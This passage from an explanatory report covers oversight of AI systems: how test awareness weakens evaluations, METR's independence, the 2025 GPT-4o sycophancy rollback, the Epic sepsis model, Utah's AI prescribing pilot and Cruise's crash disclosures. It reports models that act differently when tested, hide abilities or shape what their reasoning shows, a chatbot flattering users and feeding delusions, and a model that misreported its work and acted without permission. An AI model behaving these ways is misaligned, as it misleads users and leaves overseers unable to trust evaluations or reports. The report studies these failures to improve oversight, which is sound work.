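Test results are also weaker evidence when a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises nine in ten tests and always behaves well when it does. Of 300 trials without a failure, only about 30 could have revealed a problem. By the rule of three, those 30 exclude only failure rates above about 10% in ordinary use. An evaluator unaware of this would report an upper limit of 1%.

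Evaluators can check whether a model has recognised a test by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts, but this method is becoming less dependable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The underlying paper, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), found that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

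These trends strengthen the case for letting evaluators examine a model's internals, although AISI does not think other methods can yet fully replace visible reasoning. They also matter for METR's October conclusion that the risk was low, which METR based mainly on the models' limited abilities. If a model hid some of its ability during tests, that conclusion would be too optimistic.

### How independent METR is

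Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence. Evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for the November assessment, but Anthropic gave METR free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

Personal ties are harder to rule out. One member of the November team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict check the person's work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some AI company employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR staff from such assessments.

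METR has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, found a counting error and criticised the wording of a public report, which suggests that these ties have not made it a mere mouthpiece. But METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticises redactions. Even an evaluator that takes no money depends on access for its work, and readers cannot know whether it held back a criticism for fear of losing that access.

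Gyges's objection about power is harder to answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared evaluators inside AI companies with the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas METR works at Anthropic only because Anthropic allows it. METR could not insist on the check of computing power, and it cannot stop a release. It has the same weakness at OpenAI. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. It also reports that OpenAI says it has patched those that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this. Compulsory audits would reduce this dependence on goodwill, and accreditation could set rules on conflicts of interest.

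In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that evaluators can yet do much "verifying". Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face incident, considers most companies' safety claims too vague to prove or disprove, and argues that evaluators should instead produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then judge the evidence and tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. The November assessment falls short of that standard, mostly because of Anthropic's redactions. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's interpretation without revealing the evidence to competitors, but Anthropic would have to agree to grant that access.

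## Oversight of updates: the GPT-4o version withdrawn in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the new version four days later because it flattered users. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when that is false or harmful. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". VentureBeat (2025) reported more serious cases, in which the model supported delusions and destructive ideas.

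The thresholds in OpenAI's safety framework would not have caught this fault, because they concern dangerous abilities and the update added none. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, and its release notes gave little detail.

### What changed, and which checks the update passed

OpenAI updates a model through further training, including reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score its answers on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and appeal to users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations.

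Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times report a simpler diagnosis, that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

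Companies usually check an update first with offline tests, which run the new version on fixed sets of prompts before any user sees it. OpenAI's offline tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how models should behave, discouraged it. OpenAI also ran safety tests that could block a release, but these mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It used its tests for deception and false statements more to track progress than to stop a launch.

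Experienced staff then talk to the new version in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". This worked at least in part, because some testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy and some were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member told them the team had found the version, known internally as HH, too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had opened an internal discussion channel about sycophancy.

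The last check before general release was an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use. According to four employees, users preferred HH and were more likely to return to it daily. Given these results, OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease. It later described this as "the wrong call" and admitted that it reviewed general behaviour less formally than recognised safety risks.

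### Release, complaints and withdrawal

In a staged release, a company might give an update to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, expanding the release only if the evidence from each stage is acceptable. OpenAI began its rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday 25 April. It monitored use and feedback over the next two days, when all users already had the new version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the company had stopped at 5% over the weekend, about 25 million weekly users would have had the update, still enough to generate plenty of complaints.

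Users complained as soon as the update was live, and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with a user's messages. This was a quick fix, but such instructions usually change a model's behaviour less than training does. On Monday 28 April the company began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. The flawed version was in use for about five days in total.

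Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late-March version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, though the company described it as more balanced. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. The company did not go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

The investigation found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The cases do not prove that ChatGPT caused the crises. The withdrawn version was live for five days and is unlikely to account for most of them, which suggests that the withdrawal left much of the problem in place. In March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. At that time, OpenAI's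 investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress.

### Why user approval misled OpenAI

A thumbs-up records whether a user liked an answer when they read it. Someone who is told that a poor business plan is brilliant may press the button and lose money a year later. In its first account of the incident, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

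The A/B test was also a weak check on the training, because a model that had learned to flatter users would do well in both the training and the test. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then counted those ratings as evidence that the training had worked.

A rise in daily use also does not show that an update is good for users. People may return more often because ChatGPT is useful or because they have become dependent on it. Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may use the chatbot more.

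Average ratings can also miss harm to small groups. In a later sample of conversations, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people across ChatGPT's full user base. An A/B test with 10,000 people would include about seven such users, and the average rating would barely change even if an update harmed all of them.

### What a release-blocking test would have needed

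Testing for sycophancy was feasible in 2025. Anthropic had developed a test in 2022, and OpenAI was already working on its own. A test that could have stopped the April release would have needed prompts for which agreement was the wrong answer, such as a reckless investment or a delusion, and graders who judged whether the answer was honest and sound, regardless of what the user thought of it. One simple design would show the model the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. If the model consistently rated the user's plan higher, that would indicate flattery.

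The test had to cover the finished version, because each change had seemed harmless on its own. It also had to include long conversations with memory switched on, because OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. Finally, it had to include enough conversations to detect an increase in sycophancy. If the old version flattered users in 5% of test conversations and the new one in 10%, OpenAI would have needed about 430 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

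Comparing the update with the previous version would still not have been enough, because the March version was already too flattering. If each update is allowed to be slightly worse than the last, the model can become unacceptable after several updates. A fixed limit prevents this, provided the company sets it before seeing the results and someone has the authority to hold back an update that exceeds it, even if users like the update.

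### What OpenAI has changed since

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let volunteers try some versions early, and to publish the known limitations of even small updates.

Experts told Fortune (2025) that fully solving sycophancy would require changes to how companies develop and train models. OpenAI did change its training for GPT-5, released in August 2025, by scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores on a fixed set of messages, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and its slower reasoning version 0.040. If OpenAI used the same scoring method for both training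 and testing, these figures share a weakness with the thumbs-up ratings of April. A preliminary measurement on real conversations provides better evidence. Sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with the latest GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

Some users disliked the new model's cooler manner, and OpenAI soon adjusted it. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes a notice saying that GPT-5 would become "warmer and friendlier" and that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The same post criticizes the model for starting to use phrases such as "Great question!" Commercial pressure continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

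OpenAI extended its testing to cover responses to users in distress. It worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update of 3 October 2025. The *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the desired behaviour. OpenAI published these results on 27 October, more than three weeks after users received the update.

When OpenAI updated ChatGPT on 6 August 2026, it faced a choice similar to the one it had faced in April 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) compares the new models with earlier versions in long simulated conversations that OpenAI had deliberately made difficult. In those about self-harm, the share of messages that violated company policy rose from 3.3% for the June version to 9.9% for the new GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released the model anyway, because tests with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses.

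This time OpenAI published the bad result, and its live test counted bad responses instead of approval. OpenAI also promised to investigate why the two tests disagreed. But conversations about self-harm are a small part of ordinary use, so a live test must be very large to detect a change in how the model handles them. OpenAI did not report the size of its test with the result.

In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's bad behaviour, according to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*. The model was less inclined than its predecessor to give up on tasks, but it was not always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead without asking permission. OpenAI had promised in 2025 to treat problems such as deception as reasons to block a launch, so the cancellation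 is good evidence that the new rule has some influence on release decisions.

It is harder to establish whether the flattery has returned. OpenAI's document on the August 2026 update has no section on sycophancy. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users find ChatGPT as flattering as ever, though the reporter's five tests suggested otherwise. Five tests are too few to settle the matter, since even five responses without flattery would rule out only flattery rates above about 45%. OpenAI has begun to monitor all outside use of GPT-6 Astra in which the model operates tools, but this monitoring is for misaligned behaviour and does not cover conversations without tools.

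### What developers disclose about monitoring after release

Other developers publish little that would show whether they could catch a similar fault. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, checked the public safety frameworks of eleven companies for eight practices. Each count below is a number of companies.

| Practice after release | Clearly described | Vague | Not mentioned |
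|---|---|---|---|
| Channels for reporting problems | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws) | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Monitoring of users | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Monitoring of outputs | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Escalation and whistleblowing by staff | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Incident response | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Red teaming (deliberate attacks to find weaknesses) | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Tracing of outputs or use in other companies' products | 2 | 0 | 9 |

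Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA each described six of the eight practices clearly, OpenAI described five, and Meta described none. The companies may do more than they publish. Most of these practices are better suited to catching attackers and security flaws than a model that has become too agreeable. The comparison has no category for staged release or rollback, so a customer cannot use it to find out whether a developer could withdraw a bad update within a day.

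Reporting channels deserve more attention. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Users also reported problems with GPT-4o, yet five of the eleven frameworks mention no channel for such reports.

### Outside review of updates

No outside body was required to review the GPT-4o update in April 2025. OpenAI reserved outside testing for frontier models and risky new products, and it alone decided to release the update and then withdraw it. Scrutiny came afterwards from users, journalists and academics. For example, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) set out to compare AI companies' public statements with their observed actions.

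Lawmakers have since given authorities more information about failures, but still do not require them to review a routine chatbot update before release. Medical-device regulators, by contrast, can approve some planned changes in advance. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require reports of "critical safety incidents", which cover injuries or deaths from a stolen or uncontrolled model, some cases in which a model deceives its developer, and catastrophic harm. Flattery of users does not qualify unless it leads to catastrophic harm.

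The EU's definition also leaves out near misses. A company that released a similar update today and withdrew it before anyone linked it to a serious injury would probably not have to report the incident under any of the three laws.

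## Oversight of medical AI: the Epic sepsis model and the rules for AI devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, and can keep an unsafe product off the market. But the Epic Sepsis Model reached hundreds of hospitals without an FDA review. The model estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. Doctors need to catch sepsis early because each hour of delayed treatment can reduce survival by 8%, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*.

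The model's developer, Epic Systems, sells electronic health records used by 56% of US hospitals and health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic built and validated the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and released it in 2018.

### The 2021 validation

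An external validation tests a model on patients from a place that played no part in building it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, did this with past records from the University of Michigan's hospitals. They covered 27,697 adults and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted an alert when the score reached 6, a threshold within Epic's recommended range. These are the results by hospital stay, with some cells worked out from the published totals:

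| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and raised no alert in 83% of stays without sepsis (its specificity). Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

That last figure is low partly because sepsis is uncommon. In 1,000 stays at Michigan, about 66 patients had sepsis and 934 did not. The model flagged 22 of the 66 (33%) and 159 of the 934 (17%), so 22 of its 181 alerts (12%) were correct. For prevalence *p*, sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, the share of correct alerts is *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)). A model that caught all 66 cases but raised the same 159 false alarms would still have been correct in only 29% of its alerts.

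Staff also learned little from the absence of an alert, because sepsis occurred in 5.4% of stays without one, compared with 6.6% of all stays.

Researchers often summarise the performance of such a model by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than one without it. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The Epic model had an AUC of 0.63, well below what Epic had reported.

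Many of the correct alerts also added nothing, because doctors were already treating the patient. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, and staff would have had to investigate about 38 flagged stays to find each one.

### Epic's reply

Epic objected to the threshold, arguing that a score of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to cast a wide net, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one (quoted in Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Epic also said that hospitals had to tune the model before use and that it would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

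A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it could not have caught any of the 1,709 missed cases. The choice of threshold also does not affect the AUC, which covers every possible threshold. Epic's point about the 183 patients is stronger, since some of them might have benefited. Whether that possible benefit justifies nearly 7,000 alerts depends on how much staff time each one takes and how soon nurses begin to ignore the alerts.

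Epic and the researchers also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the Michigan team said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, was imprecise and of little use to doctors. A hospital might therefore have read an accurate report of Epic's results and still expected too much of the model.

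The first version of the Epic sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024), the model did no better than chance when it had only data from before patients received tests or treatment.

Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

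### When COVID-19 changed the patients

The pandemic caused the model to drift within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the daily number of alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before that case, the hospitals together had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

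Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If only healthy patients had left and the number of daily alerts had stayed at 953, the share would have risen to 14%. The additional 410 daily alerts must have come from sicker patients or from the model's response to a new disease. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the alerts may have been as accurate as before, but they interrupted staff 43% more often during an emergency.

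The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, after nurses complained that there were too many. It could do this without any action by Epic or a regulator. A daily count of alerts is a useful early signal because a hospital can make it before learning which patients had sepsis, but the count cannot show whether the model has become less accurate.

### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version that uses a different kind of model and that hospitals can tune on their own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed it through 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

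| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because the model had no usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

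The new version performed better than the old one at every site. At the same sensitivity, only 7% to 14% of the old version's alerts were correct. Epic's own tests of the new version had produced AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. These were much closer to the independent results than Epic's figures for the first version had been.

The sites still differed widely. MetroHealth had the best AUC and the fewest false alarms per patient without sepsis, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The thresholds ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many or far too few alerts.

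The bottom row makes the results look worse. Epic advises against relying on the model in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that period. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all cases. If the model catches 60% of the other 70%, it warns of about 42% of all cases.

Wong, Currey and colleagues also had to define sepsis partly by whether doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt such orders, so some of the cases the model predicted could have been counted as sepsis partly because of its alerts. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, which makes a large effect unlikely. All four health systems tuned the model first, so the results do not apply to hospitals that skip this step. The study was not designed to test whether the model saves lives.

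By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations still used the original, four years after the bad Michigan results were published, and nobody had ordered its withdrawal.

### Who was supposed to check the model

Epic chose the data and the definition of sepsis for its own validation, and left hospitals to set thresholds. Hospitals could check the alerts against what happened to their patients, but Wong, Currey and colleagues note that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without validating them locally. Michigan had researchers who could do this validation, but a small hospital may have nobody with the time or training. It may also reasonably assume that a product used at hundreds of hospitals has passed a test somewhere.

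The FDA did not fill the gap, because many suppliers of sepsis tools treated them as decision support and not as medical devices. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. The software must meet four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
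- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis of a recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the guidance in force since 29 January, lists software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device. Such an alarm gives a specific diagnostic output or directive, and staff who must act quickly have too little time to review its reasons. On this reading, a sepsis alarm needs clearance, though Epic's model spread without it. The guidance sets out the FDA's view of the law but is not binding, so a supplier could still argue that a sepsis score meets all four criteria because it draws on the patient's record and leaves the decision to a doctor.

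The guidance did relax the rules for slower decisions. At a March briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA staff explained that the agency will not enforce device requirements for software that offers a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking and blood test results could benefit, for example, but it would remain under FDA oversight if it predicted a heart attack within 24 hours. The emergency triage tool in the opening example would probably be a device for the same reason.

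A sepsis tool can pass FDA review. Bayesian Health, one of Epic's competitors in this field, had its application received on 6 March 2025 and its product cleared on 30 April 2026 (FDA, *510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026). MedCity News (2026) describes this as the first clearance for an AI system that monitors patients continuously for sepsis. Suchi Saria, the company's founder, said the company had worked with the FDA for years to define sepsis reliably, validate the model in different hospitals, assess missed cases and alert fatigue, and plan monitoring after release. Hospitals had used the first version of Epic's model for years before outsiders examined most of these points.

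### Clearance and planned changes

A company can bring a device to the US market by three main routes, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *A decade of review in global regulation and research*. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices. The FDA authorised 6 AI devices in 2015 and 223 in 2023.

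These routes were designed for products that stay the same. If a company needed a new application every time it retrained a model, it might leave an outdated version in use to avoid the delay. In 2019 the FDA proposed a solution called the predetermined change control plan, and it issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. The company describes the changes it plans to make in its original application, and the FDA reviews them along with the device. The company can then make those changes without applying again.

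Ardic and Dinc (2026), in *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, say such a plan should contain limits on what may change, tests for each type of change, and a link to monitoring that triggers action when the device performs worse than expected. As a hypothetical example, suppose the maker of a sepsis alarm asks to retrain it every year on each hospital's records. The plan could require every new version to catch at least 60% of cases in records set aside for testing, with at least 20% of alerts correct. The maker could not release a version that failed. Extending the alarm to children, or replacing the model with a completely different type, would probably need a new application.

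Such a plan commits the company to a pass mark before it sees the results. OpenAI had not done this for flattery when it updated GPT-4o. However, the plan covers only changes to the model. When COVID-19 changed the patient population, nobody had altered the Epic model, so a rule about alterations would not have applied, and only monitoring could have revealed the problem.

In China, as Zhang and colleagues explain, companies must lock a self-learning algorithm once it is on the market and apply again before updating it. This makes it easier to know which version the evidence describes, but it slows down fixes.

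### What the FDA learns after clearance

US rules require manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices. These adverse-event reports work better for a pump that stops than for a sepsis alarm that fails to sound, because a missed case of sepsis looks like an ordinary late diagnosis and staff may never connect it with the software. Even where the connection is clear, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) warn in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that people report few of the problems that occur with medical devices, so hospitals should not rely on such reports alone.

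Measuring performance directly would catch more problems. The FDA has moved in this direction since 2021. That year, its action plan for AI software stressed monitoring after release, and it agreed with foreign regulators on principles that include continuous monitoring. In 2025 it published draft guidance covering the whole life of an AI device. These documents mostly recommend good practice and don't contain current performance data on individual devices for hospitals to consult.

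The evidence available at authorisation is often thin as well. Of 1,357 authorised AI devices, only 34 (2.5%) had a link to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start of the study (Shroff, 2026, *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*). Researchers had evaluated only three devices on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital.

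Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research that found a higher rate of prospective testing, at 28% of AI devices. It also found that about 43% lacked clinical validation data. The rate of prospective testing is probably higher there because a company can test a device prospectively without registering a trial. By either figure, most devices reached the market without a prospective test, so hospitals are often the first to see how they perform in daily care. A simple image-measuring tool may not need a trial that measures deaths, but skipping one is harder to justify for a device that claims to warn of a fatal illness.

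### European recommendations for hospitals

European law makes the manufacturer mainly responsible for monitoring a medical device. The manufacturer must collect evidence throughout the device's life, report serious incidents and look for trends in minor ones. The AI Act adds duties for hospitals. In a survey by the European Society of Radiology, however, only 29% of respondents who used AI devices considered themselves familiar with the regulation of medical devices and their monitoring.

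The society therefore asked a panel of 14 experts to agree on recommendations, which Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues (2025) set out in *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations*. A proposal needed the support of at least 75% of the panel, and twelve of thirteen passed. Among other things, the society recommends that:

- manufacturers provide a monitoring platform with every new device, showing its original accuracy and the uncertainty around it
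- hospitals collect performance data as an institution, without depending on individual doctors to volunteer it
- all users of a device can request combined data from every site
- manufacturers review the data with users periodically, for example every 6 to 12 months.

Combined data would have helped users of the Epic model most. A hospital with a large number of false alarms could have learned whether others had the same problem or whether its own threshold was the cause. Other hospitals would also have learned of Michigan's results before they appeared in a journal, nearly two years after the last patient in the study.

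A review every six months would have been far too slow during the pandemic, though the society intends it to supplement continuous monitoring. None of the twelve recommendations specifies how far performance may fall before a hospital must switch off a device. They also depend on hospitals having staff to spare, and they are not binding on hospitals or manufacturers.

### Utah's pilot of AI prescribing

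A doctor or nurse decides what to do about each alert from the sepsis model, but Utah is testing AI systems that prescribe with less involvement from clinicians. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) that the state has allowed an AI system from the company Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit since 5 October. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Another company's AI was already renewing prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions in the state.

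A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For patients 101 to 500, the physician reviews decisions afterwards. From then on, the physician checks a weekly sample. Suppose that the reviews cover every one of the first 500 patients, that the later sample contains 20 prescriptions a week, and that the physician never finds an error. By the rule of three in its exact form, those results would support the following limits:

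| Reviewed prescriptions without an error | Highest error rate still compatible with the result (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | 3.0% |
| First 500 patients | 0.6% |
| One weekly sample of 20 | 13.9% for that week |
| A year of weekly samples (1,040) | 0.3%, if nothing has changed during the year |

An AI that makes a mistake with one patient in 100 would still have a 37% chance of getting through the first 100 without any, so a first stage without mistakes is only modest evidence. Moving to later review at that point is defensible for a mild skin treatment, where the physician can often correct a mistake before it does lasting harm, but it would be reckless for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose.

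Even after 500 results without an error, the upper bound on the error rate is much higher for small groups. For example, some acne treatments are unsuitable during pregnancy. If one patient in 50 is pregnant, the first 500 include about ten pregnant patients, and ten correct decisions rule out only error rates above 26% for that group.

All these figures assume that the physician notices every mistake. FDA staff warned at their March briefing about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. If the physician overlooks half the errors, the bounds double to about 6% after 100 patients and 1.2% after 500. Utah could measure how often physicians miss errors by adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the review. A second physician who decides on the treatment without seeing the AI's choice would be another check. Neither method would catch side effects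 that appear weeks later, so the company would also need to contact patients again.

Unlike the earlier reviews, the weekly sample is meant to detect changes, which are the main danger by then. Suppose an update raises the error rate to 2%. A weekly sample of 20 prescriptions would have a 33% chance of including at least one error, and it would take eight weeks to reach a 95% chance of finding one. By then, a service treating 1,000 patients a week would have issued about 160 wrong prescriptions. Returning to full review after every update would cut the delay to little more than a day, the time the service would take to issue the 149 prescriptions needed for a 95% chance of finding an error.

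Nash and colleagues propose a similar random check for AI that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Once radiologists stop reading those images, hospitals lose the routine comparisons that revealed mistakes, so someone has to re-read a sample. In the United Kingdom, the law still requires a human to sign off each report. Utah has allowed the human check to shrink, so the most important safety settings in the pilot are the size of the weekly sample and the number of errors that would bring back full review.

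## Oversight of driverless taxis: Cruise, Waymo and their regulators

When a driverless taxi makes a mistake, nobody is at the wheel to correct it, and the company operating it holds most of the evidence about what went wrong. Regulators therefore depend heavily on what the company tells them. In the United States, states decide whether a company may run such cars, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates safety defects nationwide. A 2023 crash in San Francisco tested both state and federal oversight.

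### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

At about 9:30 p.m., a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman on a pedestrian crossing and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM). The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7 miles an hour. The Nissan driver fled.

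The car moved because its software had misclassified the impact as a side collision and made it pull over. California requires driverless cars to be able to bring themselves to a low-risk stop. Pulling out of traffic is often a sensible way to do this, but here it put the woman at risk of further injury.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with the authorities and filed the firm's report with the state (Cruise, 2024). The lawyers examined more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors. They found that over 100 employees had been told of the dragging before the company briefed regulators on 3 October. Managers were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed Cruise for the first collision. They decided to show officials a 45-second video and answer questions, without bringing up the dragging themselves.

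NHTSA's briefing began at 10:30 a.m. The internet connection was poor, and a Cruise employee paused the video at the moment of impact and never resumed it. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video three hours later. Cruise's written crash report that afternoon left out the dragging, although the form calls for "post-crash details". The paralegal who drafted the report said he had not known about it. A follow-up report a week later also omitted it. Cruise first described the dragging in a crash report on 3 November.

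Accounts conflict about the next briefing, for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) says that the video ended when the car first stopped. All but one of the Cruise staff who attended told the lawyers that they had shown the full version, though some remembered it freezing. A search of the presenter's computer did not settle the question. Cruise also telephoned an analyst at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services. The caller says he offered to show the video, but the analyst disputes this. The CPUC received the video on 19 October.

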